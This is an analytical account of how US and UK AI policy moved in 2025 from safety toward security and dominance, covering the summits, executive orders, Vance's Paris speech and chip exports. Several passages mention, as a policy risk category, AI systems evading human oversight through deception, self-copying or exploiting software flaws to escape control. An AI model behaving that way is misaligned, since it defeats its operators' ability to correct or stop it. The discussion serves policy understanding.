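# The 2025 shift from AI safety to AI security and dominance in US and UK policy

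## AI safety in US and UK policy before 2025

In 2023 and 2024, the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom treated advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a hazard that public bodies should study, test and make safe. From early 2025, their leaders spoke of it more as a prize to win and a source of threats to national security. Each country had set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and each dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025. How much changed depends partly on what the two governments had meant by "AI safety" and how much they had built under that name.

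### What officials meant by "AI safety"

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper for Parliament, gave the broadest official definition of AI safety. It defined the term as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The definition covered almost any harm, whether deliberate or accidental, to one person or the whole world, and included physical, psychological, social and economic harms.

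Officials usually sorted the harms into three groups. The UK government (2023) used them in a discussion paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time:

- Misuse: people use an AI system for a bad purpose, such as a cyber-attack or a biological weapon.
- Societal harms: AI spreads false information, disrupts the labour market or treats some groups of people unfairly, often without anyone intending it.
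- Loss of control: an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

The discussion paper did not give accidents their own heading. A driverless car's failure to recognise pedestrians with darker skin, for example, is both an accident and a case of bias. The paper carried a notice that it did not represent government policy, but ministers used nearly the same grouping of risks in their later response on AI regulation, with "autonomy risks" in place of loss of control. The law firm Steptoe summarised that response in *UK articulates pro innovation approach to AI*.

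The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of company executives, academics and campaigners, advised the US president. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) called AI safety "expansive", covering risks from discrimination to chemical, biological and nuclear catastrophe, and urged the new US AI Safety Institute not to focus on one kind of risk. It also described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative" and noted that, by one count, 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked at what a system could do, with little attention to how people used it or how it affected society. Social harms were therefore prominent in definitions of AI safety but received little testing well before any change of government.

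### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

The UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* named misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk to focus on, a narrower scope than the definitions above. One roundtable still covered social harms, and its participants described the societal risks of existing frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023).

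Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They traced it to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control", and expressed special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They treated fairness, privacy and bias as problems of AI in daily life, such as in housing or employment. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, but they set no binding limits. Both the United States and China signed, which makes sense only if the danger lies in the technology itself, regardless of whose it is.

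Ministers were more specific at the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two ways a frontier model could pose severe risks: it might give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example through deception or by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies separately signed safety commitments. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained that these commitments set levels of risk beyond which a company would not release its model.

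China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministerial statement, which 27 countries signed. The statement's title now listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, so the economic case for AI had already moved up the agenda. Ten countries and the EU also signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to an international network of safety institutes.

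### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed the main American document, an executive order, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was very broad. It listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and risks to national security as possible results of irresponsible use, and gave federal agencies eight principles to follow, including support for workers and protection of civil rights.

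The part of Biden's executive order on frontier models was much narrower. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large, general models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyber-attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might evade human control through deception, a risk known as loss of control.

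Biden then used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defence, to create a reporting duty. Within 90 days the commerce secretary was to require companies that were developing such models, or meant to, to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them;
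- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and the steps the company had taken in response.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

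The threshold used computing power as a proxy for dangerous abilities because it is easier to measure before training starts. As a result, the threshold could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The reporting section required companies to tell the government what they were doing and what they had found, but it gave no official the power to stop a release.

### The two institutes and the testing agreements

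The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government with initial funding of £100 million. The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). It opened on the last day of the Bletchley summit. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In the founding paper, the UK government gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The first evaluations would cover abilities useful to attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and signs of loss of control, such as deceiving operators or self-copying.

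Ministers said that the AI Safety Institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It depended on companies to give it access to their models. By its third progress report, the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers and begun testing models before their public release (pre-deployment testing). But in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four big developers that had agreed to such access at Bletchley had not yet provided it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

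The Commerce Department announced the American institute during the summit in a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. Its staff were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work out how to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for new risks.

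In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum setting up a framework for the institute to receive their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. They also left out other frontier developers and made no provision for telling the public about the tests, two gaps identified in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

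By the autumn of 2024, the United States had one compulsory measure that produced reports and one voluntary measure that gave government scientists direct access to the models, while Britain had only the voluntary kind.

### Hazard, security and dominance

Three views of AI recur in the policy of these years. The hazard frame is the view that advanced AI can cause grave harm by accident, misuse or loss of control, whoever builds it. The security frame is the view that the state should deal with AI mainly where it helps hostile states, criminals or terrorists, or weakens national defences. AI dominance, a stated goal of the US government, means leading the world in AI technology, markets, standards and military use.

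Someone who holds the hazard frame worries about every way a model that can find security flaws in software could cause harm. A criminal could use it, a respectable company could release it carelessly, or the model itself could exploit a flaw to escape its operators' control. These risks don't depend on the developer's nationality, so the government's job is to ensure that every sufficiently powerful model is tested, including American and British ones, and to share what it learns with other countries. Biden's reporting duty followed this logic. Until NIST issued its own guidance, companies had to include in their reports any red-team results on finding software flaws and on self-replication.

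The security frame focuses on who will attack whom. The clearest example came later, in Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. He ordered a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary 30-day government review before companies share the most capable models with other trusted partners. He also told agencies to strengthen their networks. The Congressional Research Service described the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. Because review depends on cyber ability, a model that deceived its operators but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

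An official whose aim is dominance sees the same model as an advantage and worries that a rival will get a better one first. In this view, government should remove obstacles for developers and use the model itself. Three days after signing that order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. He also wanted those systems to be "steerable, and controllable", so a policy of dominance can still include a concern with control, at least for the government's own tools.

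Most governments hold some mixture of the three frames. Biden himself told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects in which AI would find and repair flaws in government software. The frames conflict most over delay. If an American company's new model might be dangerous, an official with the hazard frame will accept a later release to find out whether it is, while one who puts dominance first will see the delay as helping China.

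### Security work before 2025

National security was already part of both governments' AI policy before 2025. One of the risk papers that Britain published before Bletchley drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The UK institute's founding paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope, promised to draw on defence and intelligence expertise, and argued that only governments could run tests that need very sensitive knowledge. It used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems against theft, disruption and other attacks, which is much narrower than the 2025 security frame. In the US, Biden wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyber-attacks.

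The strongest example of a security focus before 2025 is TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that the US institute set up on 20 November 2024 and chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, including the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They would test models together in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. The announced fields did not include bias or misinformation. NIST said the taskforce was meant to keep American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American innovation. Apart from the Biden-era phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", little in the announcement would look odd coming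 from the next administration. The institute was also about to host the first meeting of the international safety network in San Francisco, and its officials evidently saw no contradiction between the two roles.

### The rescission

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was the 59th of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In his statement of purpose, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI, so the revocation contains no argument against AI safety. He told his advisers in a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for AI.

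The reporting duty, the only part of the American system that was mandatory for frontier developers, ended immediately. The testing agreements were voluntary, and the institute continued until the Commerce Department re-established it under a new name in June 2025. The 2015 declaration of national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which Biden's order had amended, also remained in effect, as Trump reported to the Speaker of the House in March 2025.

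## The Vance speech at the Paris summit: the case for opportunity over safety

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance explained the new administration's view of AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. His French hosts had already shifted much of their own emphasis from safety to opportunity.

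### How France widened the agenda

France and India co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists its five themes: AI for public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to the law firm Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, safety came under trust rather than having its own theme, and the aim was to build confidence based on a scientific consensus about safety and security.

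The hosts also wanted a much bigger event. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The size made agreement harder but helped France attract money for its AI industry. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in investment commitments.

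Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, said before the summit that the organisers did not want to spend their time "talking only about the risks", The News International reported. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised a shift "from science fiction to reality". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that banners in the main hall carried a similar slogan. The programme gave companies no slot to report on the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul, so some presented them in hotels around Paris. The first International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts had prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was discussed in a back room. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concludes that the hosts had "excised" discussion of risk, and that present-day harms got little attention either.

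Some scholars outside the Trump administration shared its doubts about framing AI as a hazard and welcomed the change. Mark MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, saw a chance to marginalise talk of existential risk permanently. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green at Oxford, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, also welcomed the move away from AI safety, though they were disappointed with the summit as a whole.

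### Vance's four priorities

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. The full transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), shows that he organised the speech around four priorities:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the preferred partner of other countries and businesses. The administration would make sure that companies built the most powerful systems in the US, with American chips.
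- The government would avoid "excessive regulation", which could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- American AI would stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would not let anyone turn it into a tool of censorship.
- AI would create jobs. Workers would have a seat at the table in major federal decisions, and schools would teach students to manage and supervise AI tools.

Earlier AI safety policy had also covered bias and jobs, but Vance gave them a different meaning. He used "bias" to mean political slant rather than unfair treatment, and one of his examples was an image generator that depicted George Washington as black.

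On jobs, Vance said that AI would never replace human beings. A day earlier, Christy Hoffman, general secretary of the UNI Global Union federation, had prepared remarks warning that AI would probably displace many millions of workers within five years, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Miles Brundage wrote in *Emergency blog post* that he liked Vance's emphasis on workers. But Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had helped build a team on the subject, said that nobody had a plan for achieving what Vance described.

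### The argument for putting opportunity first

Vance did not lay out his case as a formal argument. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could bring about a new industrial revolution.
2. Heavy, precautionary regulation would prevent it.
3. Demands for safety rules often come from established companies that would profit from them.
4. Authoritarian states use AI against other countries, so it matters who builds the technology and who supplies it.
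5. Governments have to choose what to focus on.
6. Therefore, governments should now concentrate on building and using AI, keep rules light, and give safety a lower priority.

Vance compared AI to the steam engine, and few people in Paris would have disputed that it could transform the economy. But large benefits don't imply small risks, because a technology powerful enough to remake industry could also do a great deal of damage. Bengio complained after the summit that leaders had not taken the major risks seriously enough.

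Vance partly accepted this point in his closing story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He described such weapons as "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison works well for misuse of AI but badly for loss of control, because a sword does nothing unless someone uses it.

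#### Would regulation stop the gains?

Vance credited an open regulatory environment with America's lead in AI, and said the United States would probably receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028. He criticised two European laws, saying that the Digital Services Act made companies police "so-called misinformation" and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, imposed legal costs so high that some small firms blocked European users.

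Neither law is about the safety of frontier models. Vance named no AI safety rule that had delayed a product, and his own government had just ended the reporting duty Biden had imposed. His examples show that badly designed rules can burden small companies, which is a weaker claim than the one he needed. Brundage shared some of Vance's worry about bureaucracy but thought certain AI safety rules, such as the draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act, were less onerous than their critics believed.

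Macron replied the same day. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports his reasoning that people would reject AI if they thought it unreliable. This is probably the best answer to Vance on regulation, because it accepts his goal of rapid adoption and disputes only the means. Whether safety rules slow adoption or speed it up by building trust is an empirical question that the compliance costs of a privacy law can't settle.

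Macron and Vance were closer than their exchange suggested. Macron also wanted to cut red tape, and he told entrepreneurs that if Europe left the field to American and Chinese champions, it might have the best rules in the world and nothing to regulate, as The National (2025) reported. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke right after Vance, who left without hearing her. She too promised less bureaucracy and announced a plan to bring total investment in European AI to €200 billion.

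The main conflict was over who could make rules for American companies, and Vance's call for light regulation was partly a trade demand. He invited other countries to copy the American model if it suited them, but said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms.

#### Who gains from safety rules?

Vance said that companies with an existing market advantage were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation. Economists and lawyers call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, for example by supporting requirements that a large company can afford but a start-up cannot.

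The suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal, since a company may profit from a rule that the public also needs. Brundage, who said he had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, pointed out that many people outside the big companies were also warning of serious risks. They included the contributors to the International AI Safety Report, which he considered well protected from industry influence. He added that company leaders had little to gain from such warnings under this administration, yet some kept making them.

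Large companies' behaviour in Paris did not fit Vance's account very well either. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios that the summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul, and that people were excited. CSIS found that many companies had met their Seoul commitment to write a safety framework, but that none presented it at the main event, where they promoted new products instead. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more urgency about AI's risks. A few weeks later Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift".

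Legislators can also write safety rules that spare small firms. Few of the "startups and the grad students" whom Vance promised to protect would have come near the main computing threshold in Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers.

His charge became more plausible in 2026, when leading AI companies openly asked for regulation. In September, Vance told reporters that their requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but he did not explain what he thought the companies would gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). The same week, he criticised AI developers for building potentially dangerous systems while demanding that governments regulate them, as the Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reported. The two criticisms are in tension, because if the companies really are building dangerous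 systems, the danger is real whatever their motives for seeking regulation.

Observers still disagreed about those motives in December 2026. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios took the requests as an admission that AI companies did not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and offered Vance's explanation as an alternative, that the companies might want to keep out competitors.

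#### Authoritarian rivals

Vance said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He warned other countries against buying cheap, subsidised technology from these regimes, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

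Vance never named China, but its vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. The warning came a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model for free and the share price of the American chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%.

This part of the speech gives good reasons to guard models and to be careful about suppliers, but no reason to avoid testing. Biden's reporting requirement had covered both security and test results, so a government can worry about theft and hazards together. Brundage, who had come to Paris partly for a side event on AI security, was pleased with the passage. He thought security had been neglected for too long and, because it was less ideological than safety, might keep bipartisan support after safety had lost it.

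Vance's argument that competition with China justified light regulation assumed that caution would make America lose its lead. He left this assumption mostly implicit in Paris but was more direct in September 2026, when reporters asked him about calls to pause AI development. He said that China was in a long-term race with the United States, and that Americans should "do things smartly" but stay ahead.

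Amodei's statement after the Paris summit contains a reply to the case for opportunity over safety that accepts the race for AI leadership. He wanted the next summit to address the need for democracies to keep the lead and the risks of AI, as well as economic change. On this view, a lead is worth having, but it doesn't protect a country from its own AI systems.

#### The choice of focus

The last step is the weakest because governments do many things at once. An energy department can approve power stations while a small institute tests models. Vance said that "focus matters", and leaders at a summit do have limited time, but the two aims compete directly only when a safety measure delays a release or makes development much more expensive. He gave no example of this.

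### Did Vance reject safety?

Vance used the word "safety" five times. He first said he had not come to discuss safety, then dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" as no way to win the AI future. He used the word twice more when warning about incumbents. In the final minute, he conceded that his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Taken literally, Vance's words ranked safety below opportunity but did not reject it, and listeners on different sides understood him that way. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, celebrated the speech as a rejection of precautionary, European-style regulation, which is one way of pursuing safety. Russell Wald of Stanford University told Reuters, in comments carried by PYMNTS, that safety was no longer "going to be the primary focus" of American policy.

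Brundage went further and suggested that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks. He reached this conclusion by elimination, since Vance had played down the other risks, and admitted he was reading between the lines. The speech offers little support for it, because Vance did not name any safety concern that he wanted to keep or an agency that should deal with it.

The dangers he described all involved people with bad intentions: thieves, censors, hostile governments and predators who target children online. He said nothing about accidents, biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. In the hazard frame, he covered only part of misuse. The concession was real but had almost no content, and later decisions would determine whether it meant anything. The law firm Mintz (2025) saw the speech as a preview of the AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January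 in Executive Order 14179.

### What the declaration said

The summit's main document was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its priorities included wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories also wanted AI to be environmentally sustainable and good for workers, and called for more international cooperation on governance. They agreed on a few concrete steps, such as a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

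At Bletchley, governments had warned of catastrophic harm. In the Paris statement, "safe" was one adjective in a list, alongside "human-centric" and "ethical" in the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, found the text so vague that it urged countries not to sign.

Vance's speech can't have caused this, because the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that officials were circulating the text to EU members on 7 February, four days before he spoke.

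China, India, Japan, Australia, Canada and France signed the summit declaration. Tasioulas and colleagues count 57 states and international bodies among the signatories, while CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. Late additions may explain some of the difference, since the French presidency expected more countries to join after the summit closed.

### Why the US and the UK did not sign

The United States gave no official reason for its refusal, as Agence Europe and the Law Gazette noted. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral action and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit the speech, in which Vance attacked foreign rules and "ahistorical social agendas" in AI. A source close to the organisers told Reuters that they had expected the refusal.

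Britain's stated complaint was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with "harder questions around national security". The government agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements at the summit on cybersecurity and sustainability. Its support for the sustainability agreement makes it unlikely that the declaration's environmental language was the obstacle. The coalition on sustainable AI that Britain joined had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

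Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington in not signing the communique. Downing Street denied this and said it did not know the American reasons. A spokesperson said Britain's decision was about the national interest and "the balance between opportunity and security", a phrase that also appears in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). A British government source told Reuters that Britain had been unable to change specific wording, and contrasted the Paris approach with that of the 2023 summit.

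The official explanation is believable but incomplete. The Paris declaration did contain little about security. But Britain had led work on the Bletchley Declaration, which also lacked practical clarity about governance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what in the Paris text the government disagreed with.

Britain also had an obvious diplomatic motive for its refusal. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and the British government was trying to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's reputation for safe and trustworthy AI at risk. None of this proves that Washington influenced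 the decision.

In July 2025 Twycross (2025), a minister who had taken a question on the subject in the House of Lords, repeated the government's February explanation in a letter to another peer. She added that Britain still intended to legislate on AI, and that any law would have to fit within a "global approach to AI security".

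## What "AI dominance" means as a US national goal

Dominance became official US policy on 23 January 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Less than three weeks later, Vance promised in Paris that American AI would remain the "gold standard".

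The order defines artificial intelligence by citing an existing statute but does not define dominance. It names no rival and sets no measure or date. The word "sustain" implies that the United States was already dominant. The order also uses "leadership", apparently to mean the same thing, although a country can lead by a narrow margin without being dominant.

The missing definition matters because dominance is the test for everything else in the order. The order told agencies reviewing Biden-era actions to suspend, revise or rescind, where the law allowed, anything that was or might be an obstacle to dominance. An official who thinks dominance means selling the most chips will find different obstacles from one who thinks it means having the strongest army. A later order, issued in December 2025, tied dominance more closely to deregulation, stating that it would require American companies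 to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026).

Trump had used the word before, when he began calling for American "energy dominance" in 2017. That goal went beyond the older aim of energy independence, and in February 2025 he created a National Energy Dominance Council. He presents regulation as a main obstacle to dominance in both energy and AI. Energy dominance is easier to check, because oil and gas production can be measured in barrels and cubic metres. The United States was already the largest producer of both. Customers also use up oil when they burn it, whereas they can use a chip for years, possibly to build a model that competes with American ones.

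### Five meanings

Officials have filled the gap in at least five ways.

In September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said of the AI race that "the metric is market share". The United States wins, in his view, if most of the world uses the whole American "stack" of chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that if American companies had, say, 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If the Chinese company Huawei had 80%, he said, the United States would have done something very wrong.

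On another occasion, Sacks applied the 80% to American technology's share of "global compute", the world's computing power for AI, as MeriTalk reported. A Chinese model running on American chips counts as an American success on that measure, but as a Chinese one if you count models. Neither version covers the many possible outcomes in which no country has an 80% share.

Dominance can mean having **the most capable models**. Vance took this view in Paris when he promised that companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's side of the chip dispute also relies on this definition. The natural measures are scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and how many months the best Chinese model trails the best American one.

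One meaning of dominance is military advantage, measured by how fast the armed forces put AI to use. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A country could have the best models and still do badly on this measure if its military was slow to use them.

**Technical standards.** "Standard" has two senses here. Sacks meant the product that everyone builds on when he said he wanted the American stack to "become the standard", in a talk reported by CIO Dive. The Commerce Department also meant the formal specifications that engineers negotiate in international bodies, and in June 2025 it told the US institute to secure American dominance there. A product becomes the standard through market share, but dominance in formal specifications takes years of committee work and can be measured by whose proposals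 pass.

**Being first to much more powerful AI.** In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks. On this view, only getting there first matters. Sacks disagreed in August 2025, writing that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and welcoming the competition between five major American companies. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that a single model dominating all others now looked far-fetched.

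The White House's newer vocabulary is weak evidence that this last view has won. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The phrase has since appeared in official texts about ordinary AI chips.

The five aims often support each other. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assumes they do, predicting that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and collect the economic and military benefits. But in practice the aims also conflict, most sharply over chips. Another conflict arises when a company publishes its model for anyone to download, which spreads American technology quickly but also gives it to China.

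### Selling chips to China

Whether selling AI chips to China advances American dominance depends on whether dominance means market share, better models or military strength. If Nvidia sells ten thousand chips to a Chinese laboratory, a larger share of the world's compute runs on American chips, and the laboratory's engineers keep learning Nvidia's software. But the laboratory can also train a better model sooner, which shrinks the American lead in models. If the Chinese army gets access, the American military lead shrinks too.

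#### The case for selling

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees chip sales as a way to make China dependent. In July 2025 he said that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping the best chips at home. Croucher (2026) explains the reasoning in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*. A Chinese laboratory that builds on Nvidia's products pays an American company, trains its staff on American tools and finds it expensive to switch. If Nvidia leaves, the same money goes to Chinese chipmakers, who will later compete with American firms everywhere else, and Washington can no longer threaten to cut off the supply.

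Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called export controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%. In April 2026 he argued that China has plenty of energy and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

#### The case for refusing

Bessent's camp wants to keep as much of the technology as possible out of China. Its argument works as long as controls delay China's progress and make catching up more expensive, even if they don't stop that progress for good. Its members can also point out that Nvidia's revenue is not the same as American power, since the sales that bring it in can make Chinese customers more capable.

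As Croucher argues, the main question is whether Washington can control the dependence it creates. Dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it controls the supply. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and has been accused of passing some to blacklisted Chinese buyers, which it strongly denies. If chips reach China this way, China gains computing power without giving the United States any of the promised influence.

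China's own behaviour is the best evidence on this question, and I think it hurts the sellers more than their opponents.

After Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chinese regulators pressed technology firms to stop ordering the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. Beijing later restricted purchases of the H200, a better chip that Washington had approved. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said that the more influential people in Beijing want to wean the country off Nvidia altogether. If China plans to stop buying from Nvidia anyway, American sales mostly help it through the transition. But the same evidence supports one of Huang's claims, that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does.

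#### The rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since the Biden administration to protect American companies' lead, as Catalini and Rugaber explain in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split*. Trump at first loosened the controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, dropped a Biden rule on worldwide chip exports two days before it was to take effect. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

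The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips. They would now decide case by case, if the exporter met several conditions:

- The chip must fall below two limits: a "total processing performance" of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.
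- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users linked to China and seven other places.
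- An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before they leave the country.

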